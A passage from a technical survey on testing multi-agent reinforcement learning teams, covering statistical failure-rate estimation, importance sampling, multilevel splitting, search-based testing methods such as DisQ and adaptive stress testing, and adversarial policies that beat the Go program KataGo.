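The figure of 10^26 counts every joint state that ten robots could be in, but a trained team may reach very few of them. If the policies and the environment are deterministic and every run starts from the same state, the team passes through at most 201 joint states in 200 steps. A tool that builds the model outward from the starting state never generates the others.

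Randomness and loose starting conditions reduce this advantage. If each of the ten robots may slip or not slip at every step, one joint state can have 2^10 = 1,024 successors. If the specification allows the robots to start anywhere, the starting positions alone already include all 10^26 combinations. Restricting the starts to the loading bays the robots actually use can therefore make a check possible, but the result applies only if the operator keeps to those bays.

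Symmetry reduces the number of states to check when robots are interchangeable. If ten robots run the same network and have the same task, it does not matter which of them is in which cell. The number of position combinations then falls by a factor of about 10! = 3.6 million, to roughly 3 × 10^19, which is still far too many to check. The reduction is much larger for many agents with few individual states. For example, 100 robots that can each be idle, loading, driving or charging have 4^100, or about 10^60, joint states. If only the number of robots in each state matters, 176,851 cases remain. Robots with different destinations or memories are not interchangeable, so this kind of counting works only if the model omits those details.

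Sparse interaction reduces the work of checking the most. If ten robots work as five pairs on separate floors, each with its own 20 by 20 grid, five checks of 160,000 position combinations replace one check of about 10^26. Independence also makes planning easier in theory. For teams whose combined observations reveal the full state, finding a good joint policy is NEXP-complete in general but NP-complete if no agent affects another's movements or observations, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011). Robots that share a floor affect each other at least occasionally, so checking them in pairs requires showing that a third robot cannot invalidate the result.

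The complexity class of a problem does not show whether a particular system has structure that makes it easier to check. A hardness result means that no known method is fast on every input, but the inputs that slow a method down may look nothing like a trained network. VENUS, a network verifier from Imperial College London, addresses an NP-complete problem, yet Kouvaros reports that it went from handling networks with a few thousand nodes to networks with millions in four years.

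Policy size also doesn't reliably predict how long verification takes. Hosseini and colleagues tested two CartPole policies, one with a single layer of 32 recurrent units and one with two layers of 16. They checked whether the pole always stays within a given angle and the cart always stays near the centre. This property is unbounded in time, so no method can settle every case of its kind. The tool took less than 12 seconds for each of the four angles tested on the two-layer policy, but on the single-layer policy it took over two hours for one angle and ran out of time for two others.

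Even a polynomial-time problem can be infeasible to solve if its input is a list of 10^26 states. An engineer can learn more about a particular team by checking a small version first, then adding robots, cells or time steps one at a time and measuring how quickly the time and memory required grow.

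## Estimating how often the team fails in simulation

Simulation avoids the explosion in joint states. It estimates the failure probability, with a margin of error that depends on the number of episodes.

### Running episodes and reporting an interval

The engineer first fixes the starting distribution, which gives a probability to every start that the specification allows. The simulator draws a start from this distribution, runs a full episode with fresh random numbers, and repeats this n times. A program marks each episode as a pass or a failure. If k episodes fail, the estimate is k/n, and the engineer reports an interval around it.

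Each episode counts as one trial because the robots in it affect each other, so 1,000 episodes with ten robots each give 1,000 trials rather than 10,000. If the robots carry hidden states from one episode to the next, the episodes are not independent either.

A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever that probability is. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many tools use formulas that don't guarantee this. One is the textbook Wald interval, k/n ± 1.96√(k(n − k)/n³), where k is the number of failures in n episodes. When there are no failures, the interval has zero width, so even after a single episode it would put the team's failure probability at exactly zero.

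The recommended confidence interval for the failure probability is the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. If the team fails in k episodes, the upper end is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the probability at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance. For 3 failures in 1,000 episodes, the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%.

The engineer should choose n in advance. Budde and colleagues warn that recalculating the interval after every episode and stopping once it is narrow enough makes even Clopper-Pearson unsound. An engineer who wants to check the results as they come in needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value.

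### How many episodes a claim needs

If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after n clean episodes is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean episodes, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the team fails in at most about one episode in a thousand.

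Hoeffding's inequality covers any number of failures. It states that the estimate misses p by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the accepted chance of error, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence therefore takes 18,445 episodes. The formula is convenient for planning but very wasteful for rare failures:

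| Failure rate | Clean episodes for a 95% upper bound at this rate | Episodes to measure this rate with a 10% standard error | Hoeffding, with a margin equal to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9,900 | 18,445 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 99,900 | 1.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 1.8 × 10¹² |

At a tenth of a second per episode, one processor would take about three and a half days to run 3 million episodes and over 5,000 years to run 1.8 × 10¹². Hoeffding's formula requires so many episodes because it must also hold when p is 1/2, where the number of failures varies most. The number varies much less when failures are rare, but the formula doesn't account for this. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval, so there is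 no reason to report the wider one.

The third column follows from a formula in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026). The relative variance of a plain simulation estimate is (1 − p)/(pn), so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

A team's failure rate has to be well below its target for the team to be likely to pass a test that allows no failures. If the rate is exactly one in a million episodes, the team has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million episodes without a failure. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million episodes to establish the same bound.

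*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) uses a Bayesian test for learned policies. The test starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally plausible. After s successes and v violations, the belief about the success rate is a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, and the probability above the required rate is the confidence that the policy complies. The test stops when the confidence for or against compliance is high enough. For a required success rate of 99% at 95% confidence, 298 episodes without a violation would suffice, one fewer than in the table.

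With these settings, however, the test as described would reject every team after its first episode. The uniform prior puts 99% of its weight on success rates below 99%, and one successful episode lowers that only to 98%, which is still enough for rejection. A strict requirement therefore needs a minimum number of episodes or a different prior.

### From one robot to a fleet

Suppose a warehouse has 500 robots that each do 100 jobs a day, and each job has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ending with a dropped load. The fleet does 50,000 jobs a day, so the expected number of dropped loads is at most 0.05 a day, or about 18 a year. This holds even if the failures are not independent, because the expected total is always the sum of the expected numbers for each job.

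To keep the expected number of failures at one a year, the failure rate per job must be at most 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 55 million simulated jobs without a failure. The jobs must be independent trials, so jobs that share an episode do not count separately.

Adding up the robots' collision rates counts each collision twice, once for each robot involved. It is simpler to simulate the whole floor for many shifts and count the shifts that have a collision.

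### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose two robots, A and B, collide at a doorway only if A's sensor fails and B brakes late. The two events are independent, and each happens in one episode in a thousand. Plain simulation would show, on average, one collision in a million episodes.

The engineer raises the probability of each event to 1/2, so about a quarter of the episodes end in a collision. The engineer then weights each collision by its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator, which here is (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶. Averaging the weights over all episodes, with zero for episodes without a collision, gives 1/4 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, the correct rate. It takes about 300 episodes to get a standard error of 10% of that rate, compared with 100 million in plain simulation.

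In general, the simulator makes many random choices in an episode, and the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

w = ∏ₜ P(uₜ | sₜ) / q(uₜ | sₜ).

Here uₜ is what the simulator draws at step t in state sₜ, P is its real probability and q is its altered probability. The engineer has to know both probabilities, which is rarely possible with a game engine.

The altered simulator must also give every failure that can really happen some chance of occurring. If it never lets the robots slip, the estimate will omit all collisions caused by slipping, and nothing in the results will show this. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) avoid this by drawing a fraction α of the starting states from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 −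 α). Binomial intervals such as Clopper-Pearson do not apply to weighted results, so Dietrich and colleagues derive a bound from the measured variance and the largest possible weight.

The gain from weighting the runs depends on how well the engineer can guess where the failures are. A simulated drone with 12 state variables had a true failure rate of about 1.37%. A million weighted runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from a million plain runs. The region the researchers had learned did not include all the failures.

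The weights become very uneven when many agents interact. Suppose each robot has a 50% chance of going and a 50% chance of waiting at every step, and the altered simulator changes these to 60% and 40%. The average squared weight is 1 in plain simulation, and each altered choice multiplies it by 1.042. This average is roughly the number of altered episodes needed to match one ordinary episode, before counting the benefit of seeing more failures.

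| Altered choices | Average squared weight |
|---|---|
| One robot at 5 critical steps | 1.2 |
| One robot at all 200 steps | 3,500 |
| Ten robots at all 200 steps | 3 × 10³⁵ |

In the last case, a few episodes with enormous weights would determine the estimate, and a test of any practical size would probably include none of them. Importance sampling therefore works best when the engineer changes only a few agents at a few moments.

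In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues surrounded a self-driving car with simulated vehicles that normally drove as people do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network set the probability that the most dangerous vehicle would make a hostile manoeuvre. Most moments in traffic are harmless and contribute nothing to the network's training, so the researchers removed them from the data and joined the critical ones together. In a related experiment, this removed 99.3% of all time steps.

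On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about 1.6 times per ten million episodes of natural traffic and 3.2 times per thousand episodes of the altered traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within the test's precision. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million episodes of natural traffic, but 91,000 of altered traffic on average. With a real car surrounded by virtual traffic, 156 tests were enough on one test track and 117 on another.

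A follow-up, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), also starts the training episodes in critical states. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) builds the approach into a test that an outside body could run without access to the car's software. At each critical moment, the test picks the vehicle with the highest criticality. This measure combines how likely each possible manoeuvre is with how likely it is to cause a crash, summed over all the vehicle's possible manoeuvres. All the other vehicles keep driving naturally, so only one vehicle's choices affect the weight at that moment.

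The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles in simulation, about 1,000 times the human rate. It also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. Importance sampling saves the most work on systems that rarely crash. It is hardly needed for one that crashes every 330 miles, because about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would measure that rate to within 30%.

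These studies test one vehicle among partners whose behaviour has known probabilities. When testing a whole team, the engineer can alter the starting positions, sensor noise, slips and any outside traffic in the same way. The engineer can alter the team's own choices only if the policies are random, and must then weight those choices too.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common and concentrates computation on episodes that are already approaching failure, without changing any of the simulation's probabilities. For two robots, the stages could be coming within 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 metres of each other, and then contact.

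1. The simulator runs 1,000 episodes, stopping each one when the robots come within 8 metres or the episode ends. Suppose 100 of them reach 8 metres.
2. The simulator saves the full state of those 100 episodes, including the robots' hidden states, and discards the rest.
3. It makes ten copies of each saved state and continues all 1,000 with new random numbers until they reach 4 metres or end.
4. It repeats this for every stage and multiplies the success fractions.

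If a tenth of the runs succeed at each of the six stages, the collision probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, where every saved state is equally likely to lead to the next stage, the 6,000 partial episodes give a standard error of about 23% of that probability. Plain simulation would need more than 18 million episodes for the same precision.

Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, applied splitting to two self-driving cars that move into the same free lane from opposite sides. One car can notice the other and turn back. The researchers drew six nested ellipses around each car, and a run reaches a stage when the two matching ellipses touch. They defined stages this way because both cars are moving, so stages based on fixed places on the road would not work.

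When the aware car noticed the other car late, splitting gave a collision probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and plain simulation gave 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. This agreement supports the splitting method. With the earliest warning, splitting gave 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, but plain simulation produced no collisions, so it could not be used to check that estimate.

Splitting avoids the uneven weights of importance sampling, but it needs a measure of progress towards failure. With ten robots, the smallest distance between any two is an obvious choice, but it can mislead because most of the copied runs will be ones where robots routinely pass each other closely and safely. For a deadlock caused by two robots' incompatible memories, there may be no useful measure. If no run reaches the next stage, the estimate is zero, even though the failure may be possible.

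The simulator must also be able to save and restore the complete state of an episode, and enough randomness must remain after copying for the copies to diverge. If the policies and the environment are deterministic, all ten copies repeat the same episode. Copies of one episode also share a past, so they are not independent trials. Engineers therefore repeat the whole procedure (100 times in the study by Zaker and colleagues) and can judge the error from how much the results vary.

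### RNN-ProVe: sampling the memories an agent can really have

In simulations of whole episodes, a robot may rarely reach the situation the engineer cares about. RNN-ProVe, the method by Marzari and Marchesini, instead starts from a fixed situation, such as a robot standing next to an obstacle. It estimates the share of the robot's possible memories that would lead it to choose a bad action, since calculating this share exactly is #P-hard.

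During training, the method records each environment state and the agent's hidden state at that point. It uses these pairs to train a classifier that predicts whether a hidden state can occur in a given environment state. To check an environment state, it draws hidden states at random, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and runs the policy on each. The estimate is the share of accepted hidden states that lead to the undesired action.

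The total margin of error ε has three parts:

ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver.

The classifier's error rate on a separate validation set is ê. The margin ε_clf covers the uncertainty from the limited size of that set, and ε_ver covers the uncertainty from the limited number of accepted hidden states. The method divides the allowed chance of error, δ, between these two margins, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the size of each sample. With a classifier that is 99% accurate, a total margin of 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence could consist of 1 point for ê and 2 points each for ε_clf and ε_ver. Each sample would then need about 10,400 hidden states.

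Marzari and Marchesini tested the method on their obstacle-avoidance and box-pushing tasks. The table shows their results with a million random hidden states per test. The slow baseline uses the same classifier as a filter, but it calculates the share instead of estimating it from samples. The margins hold with 99% confidence.

| Task | RNN-ProVe | Margin, in percentage points | Slow baseline | Sampling without the classifier |
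|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, 8 by 8 grid | 13.37% | 1.05 | 13.01% | 21.24% |
| One robot, 16 by 16 grid | 0.79% | 2.61 | Out of time | 4.94% |
| Two agents, 10 by 10 grid | 1.18% | 1.76 | Not applicable | Not reported |
| Two agents, 20 by 20 grid | 1.73% | 2.12 | Not applicable | Not reported |

On the 8 by 8 grid, the baseline took over 17 minutes and RNN-ProVe took 0.02 seconds once it had a classifier. Because both used the same classifier, their agreement supports the sampling but not the classifier. A test on the 4 by 4 grid is better evidence for the classifier, because there the researchers could determine exactly which memories were possible. The baseline gave 1.44% when it filtered memories exactly and 1.43% when it used the classifier.

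The box-pushing results are less informative. On the 20 by 20 grid, the interval runs from zero to 3.85%, so the agents may never make the mistake. Testing more hidden states would narrow the interval, but the margin would always include the classifier's error of 0.77 percentage points.

The margin also assumes that the classifier is as reliable on the hidden states it accepts as on the validation set. On the 16 by 16 grid, it accepted only about one in eight candidates. Its measured error rate is 1.64%, and if it wrongly accepted that share of all candidates, 13% of the accepted ones would be errors. The true uncertainty could therefore be larger than the reported margin.

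RNN-ProVe's percentages give a memory that arises once in a million episodes as much weight as one that arises every day. They are therefore not failure rates per episode, and they cannot show that a team collides in fewer than 1% of its episodes. They do show which situations a policy handles unreliably, and the researchers used them to map the dangerous cells of the 8 by 8 grid. RNN-ProVe also cannot measure very rare mistakes, because Hoeffding's formula determines the sample size here too.

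### What more episodes cannot fix

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. Suppose the robots start clustered around the doorway in 1% of simulated episodes but 20% of real ones. If they collide once in a thousand clustered starts and never otherwise, the simulated failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the real rate is 1 in 5,000. Simulating a billion episodes would produce a very narrow interval around a rate that is one twentieth of the real one. Reporting the failure rate separately for each kind of start lets the operator recalculate the total once it is known how often each kind occurs in reality.

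An inaccurate simulator is harder to correct. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the traffic simulator used for the Autoware test, notes that a crash rate is accurate only if the simulated traffic represents real driving. Liu and colleagues built human error into the simulator by letting each simulated driver occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjusted the error rates until the simulated crash statistics resembled real ones. The simulator then produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because of this tuning, the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They had no real data for checking the simulator's traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

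If a simulator doesn't model wet floors, weighting or splitting its episodes can't account for the failures that wet floors cause. Only measurements from the real system can reveal this simulation-to-reality gap.

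## Searching for failures, unfamiliar partners and hostile opponents

Random episodes are a slow way to find rare failures, and developers cannot tell from a failure rate alone what to repair. Search-based testing uses the results of earlier episodes to choose later ones that are more likely to fail. The share of episodes that fail therefore does not estimate the failure rate in operation.

### A genetic search over starting states

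Gross and colleagues define a test case as a starting state, such as the positions of the robots and their targets. They execute it by running one episode from that state with the trained policies. A fitness function measures how close the episode came to a failure, and a failure criterion defines what counts as one. At the doorway, fitness could increase as the two robots get closer to each other, and contact could count as a failure. Gross and colleagues base fitness on the team's total reward, with lower reward meaning higher fitness.

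Their search technique is a genetic algorithm:

1. It draws 200 random starts and runs an episode from each.
2. It keeps the two starts with the lowest rewards as parents.
3. It builds 200 new starts by taking each coordinate from one parent or the other, and shifts about one coordinate in ten by a limited random amount.
4. It runs the new starts and repeats the cycle until it has used up its budget of 1,000 episodes, which is enough for five populations.

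The search can only make progress if similar starts have similar outcomes. In these tests, the algorithm controlled the agents' starting positions and the simulator redrew everything else for each episode, so a start could score badly through bad luck. The positions accounted for 7.0% of the variation in reward in Simple Spread with two agents. They accounted for only 0.4% in the game Knight Wizard Zombies, so the search had almost no information to guide it there.

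Gross and colleagues needed a failure criterion that works in every environment, so they count an episode as a failure if its reward is among the lowest 5% that random testing produced for the same team. Such an episode is poor for that team but may not break any safety rule. In two-agent Simple Spread, agents with separate networks collided in 47.6% of the failures and in 21.7% of the other episodes. An engineer who has a written specification should instead count violations of it as failures.

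### DisQ: disagreement between agents as a warning

Many agents choose their actions with a Q-function. Q_i(o_i, a) is agent i's estimate of the return if it takes action a after observing o_i and then keeps choosing the action with the highest estimate. When a team trains on a shared reward, all its members receive the same return, so their best Q-values should roughly agree. DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values", measures how far apart they are:

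D(s) = Σ_{i<j} | max_a Q_i(o_i, a) − max_a Q_j(o_j, a) |.

The sum covers every pair of agents. A state has a Q-value gap if D(s) exceeds a threshold λ.

Suppose robot A's best Q-value at the doorway is 9 and robot B's is 2. The robots will get the same return, so at least one estimate is off by 3.5 or more. A's estimate may fit a partner that gives way, while B's fits a long stand-off. The gap can signal a fault but doesn't prove one, because a robot that sees a blocked corridor should predict a lower return than a partner that cannot.

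Agreement between the estimates is much weaker evidence that the robots will coordinate. If each robot's estimate assumes that the other gives way, both values are 9, the gap is zero and the robots collide. Two robots that run copies of the same network on identical observations always have a gap of zero. DisQ would therefore skip the symmetrical doorway, a clear example of the coordination failures it is meant to find.

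DisQ is a filter that works with any generator of test cases. It uses the first 25 episodes of the budget to set λ at a level that about 10% of starts exceed. It then computes D for each new start, which takes one evaluation of each agent's network and no simulation, and runs an episode only if there is a gap. The genetic version gives a start without a gap the worst possible fitness.

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four environments. They ran Simple Spread with two to six agents and the other three with two agents each. In Speaker Listener, one agent can send messages but not move, and the other has to reach the right landmark. In Coin Collector, the agents gather coins on a grid within a time limit. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. Each team learned by deep Q-learning, with either one shared network or a separate network for each agent.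 The table shows the percentage of executed episodes that failed, over 25 repetitions of each test.

| Environment and networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread with 2 agents, shared | 5.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Simple Spread with 2 agents, separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
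| Simple Spread with 3 agents, shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Simple Spread with 3 agents, separate | 5.0 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| Coin Collector, shared | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| Coin Collector, separate | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

Adding the DisQ filter to the genetic search raised the failure rate per executed episode in eight of the 16 combinations of environment, team size and training method tested, and lowered it in the other eight. The filter roughly doubled the failure rate in Speaker Listener and did nothing useful in Knight Wizard Zombies. In Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network, it steered the tests away from failures.

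In all 16, the plain genetic search found more failures in total because DisQ skipped most candidates. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, for example, the plain search found 2,691 failures in 25,000 episodes, and the version with DisQ found 1,008 in 4,444. DisQ is therefore worth using when episodes take a long time to run, as in a slow physics simulator, but otherwise it is better to run every candidate.

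DisQ needs access to separate Q-values for each agent. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO output action probabilities, which two agents can agree on while facing very different returns. MAPPO, a common multi-agent version of PPO, learns to estimate returns, but its agents normally share one estimator, so the disagreement that DisQ measures cannot arise. The Q-values must also be accurate. A tenth of the way through training in two-agent Simple Spread with a shared network, only 2.7% of the randomly drawn starts that DisQ selected led to failures, about half the rate for random testing.

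DisQ's other main limit is that it checks only starting states. With separate networks in two-agent Simple Spread, 22.3% of failures had a gap at the start, 59.5% developed one only later, and 18.2% never had one. Checking for gaps throughout the episode could catch more failures, but it would require running the episodes that DisQ is designed to avoid. In Knight Wizard Zombies with a shared network, 85.4% of failures never had a gap, so even checking throughout the episode would have missed them.

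### Varied failures and likely failures

A genetic search can produce many versions of one failure, since every new start descends from the two worst in the previous population. *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MASTest, which looks for variety as well as failures. It rewards behaviour that differs from earlier tests, both for single agents and for the whole team, and it changes agents' actions at critical moments.

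The failures that MASTest found were 30% to 104% further apart on average than those from other methods in Coop Navi, a navigation task, and 74% to 370% further apart in the strategy game StarCraft II. The number of distinct failure patterns it found was also 50% to 500% higher across the two. However, the team did not choose the changed actions. A failure that follows one shows that the team cannot recover from an odd move by one of its members, but the engineer still has to find out whether such a move can happen.

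A search can also look for failures other than crashes and low team scores. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) looks for episodes in which agents share the reward unevenly, such as when one service robot stands idle while the others do all the work. It measures evenness with Jain's index, (Σxᵢ)² / (N Σxᵢ²), where xᵢ is agent i's total reward and N is the number of agents. For three agents, the index is 1 if each earns 10 points and 1/3 if one earns all 30.

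FairTest evolves whole episodes instead of starting states. It favours episodes in which a trained predictor forecasts an unfair result or the agents' networks rate different actions almost equally. In three environments with two learning algorithms and a budget of 18,000 episodes per run, it found on average 221% more unfair episodes than the best of four other methods. MASTest was one of the four, but it defines failure by whether the team does its job, so the comparison does not show which method searches better in general.

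**Adaptive stress testing.** Many failures that a search finds are too unlikely to matter. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no driving policy could avoid the crash. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe in detail, therefore looks for the most likely failure. It varies the disturbances, meaning everything random in the environment, such as wind, sensor noise and the behaviour of pedestrians. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state, the search tries to maximise

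Σₜ log p(xₜ | sₜ), over episodes that end in a failure.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and it gives each step a score, so reinforcement learning can do the search. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator returns the likelihood of each disturbance and whether a failure has occurred, and the learning algorithm's reward combines the two.

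Suppose two robots collide if they slip three times in a row, with probability 1/10 each time, or if a sensor fails, with probability 1/10,000. The most likely failure is the three slips, at 1 in 1,000. The team's collision probability is higher because it includes every way to collide. A thousand different failures with probability 1 in 100,000 each would together add more to the collision probability than the three slips, but a search for the most likely failure would rank each of them lower.

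Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters with two or three planes. They also searched for encounters in which the new system fails and its predecessor does not. The same comparison would suit a team in which one agent has just received a new policy.

| Method | What it varies | What guides it | What it needs besides a simulator |
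|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | Starting states | Low reward | Control of the starting state |
| DisQ | Which starts to run | Disagreement between Q-values | The agents' Q-values |
| MASTest | Agents' actions at critical moments | Failures and variety | A way to override actions |
| Adaptive stress testing | Disturbances | Failures and their likelihood | Probabilities for the disturbances |

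### Opponents trained against a frozen policy

A hostile opponent can deliberately choose actions that are rare in ordinary behaviour. To test against one, the engineer freezes the policy under test, usually called the victim, and trains an adversary with a scheme that rewards it when the victim fails. Because the victim no longer changes, it is part of the adversary's environment, so any single-agent learning algorithm can be used to train the adversary.

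The trained adversary gives a lower bound on how badly the victim can do, since a better adversary might win more. If it wins 97% of games, that refutes any claim that the victim wins at least half its games against every opponent. The engineer also has to limit what the adversary may do, because a robot free to ram others can cause a collision with any partner. *Diversity-oriented testing for competitive game agent via constraint-guided adversarial agent training* uses constraints for a different purpose, adding them during training in StarCraft II to push adversaries towards different kinds of failure.

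The best-known target of these attacks is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than people. It learned by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported an adversary that beat KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives the adversary's win rate against a 2022 version as 97%. The adversary had access to the outputs of KataGo's network but not to its weights.

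The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. As *Adversarial policies in Go* explains, it builds a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds the ring of stones that KataGo has formed. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but continues to rate its position as winning until long after the stones are lost. More computation did not remove the weakness, as the attack could still succeed when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers also learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

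KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions with such rings. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against this defence and two of their own. For the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network.

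| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examines per move | Attack wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Gets KataGo to give away two stones when the rules forbid its recapture | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
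| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, and most of the new attacks were variations on the old one that a human player would handle easily. The attacks also needed little computing power. The one that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim. The defences did make attacks harder, since none of these win rates reaches the original 97%. The vision transformer's defeat rules out convolutional networks as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program trained only against an opponent that plays the way it does is unlikely to explore positions that neither of them would create.

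The latest version in those tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates do not apply to the current KataGo. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, the former world champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people can reliably beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically, as if they had no idea how to play. His claim is consistent with the research, but the report does not specify a version of KataGo or include game records.

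A month earlier, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo two games to one, according to 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. That result provides little evidence about adversarial attacks, because Shin played careful, conventional Go and the rules helped him. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points in the second game, and that KataGo was limited to 20 seconds per move. The best-supported conclusion is that the weakness to such attacks outlasted several serious attempts to remove it and that nobody has shown it to be gone.

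### Partners that the team has never met

An unfamiliar partner can cause a failure without being hostile. Suppose one training run at the doorway produces a team in which A always goes first, and a second run produces a team in which B always goes first. Each team always succeeds on its own. If robot A from the first run meets robot B from the second, both go and they collide. If A from the second run meets B from the first, both wait forever. If each habit emerges in half of all training runs, robots from different runs succeed in half of their encounters, collide in a quarter and deadlock in a quarter.

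Zero-shot coordination is an agent's ability to work with a partner it has never trained with. In the usual test, called cross-play, the developer trains several teams separately, combines agents from different teams and compares their results with those of the original teams. A large drop shows that the agents rely on habits that only their original teammates share. The test takes little extra work because the developer only needs to repeat the training with different random seeds.

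Melting Pot, a test suite from Google DeepMind, extends the idea to games that mix cooperation and competition. It places the agents under test among a background population of policies they did not train with, and scores only the agents under test. The scores depend on which policies are in the background population. The partners are also a sample, so 10,000 episodes with the same five partners still give a sample of only five partners.

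Human partners are the hardest to test with because they are slow and expensive, and they change their behaviour as they get to know the agents. A hundred episodes may take days to collect, and even if none contained a failure, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) put people and language-model agents into the same kind of traffic problem, where the travel time on a road depends on how many others choose it. After a shared warning, the agents kept avoiding the less crowded road, which left all of them with longer journeys. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, and no agent did. The study attributes this to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model respond to the same message in the same way, which is the doorway problem on a larger scale. People differed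 in stable ways, which may have spread them over both roads, although the experiment did not isolate this effect.

Groups that mixed people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone. But when agents made up about half of a group or more, they had higher costs than the people in it. Reporting only the group's average would hide this difference, so the study recommends reporting costs separately for each type of participant.

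### Teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents now work in teams on software, schedules and purchases. Their joint state includes every message and file they have written, and nobody can list the possible next states or their probabilities. This rules out model checking, so researchers have to rely on experiments. Two studies from 2026 compared teams with a single agent doing the same work. Both took models that developers had trained as individual assistants and used written instructions to give them roles or users, without training them as a team.

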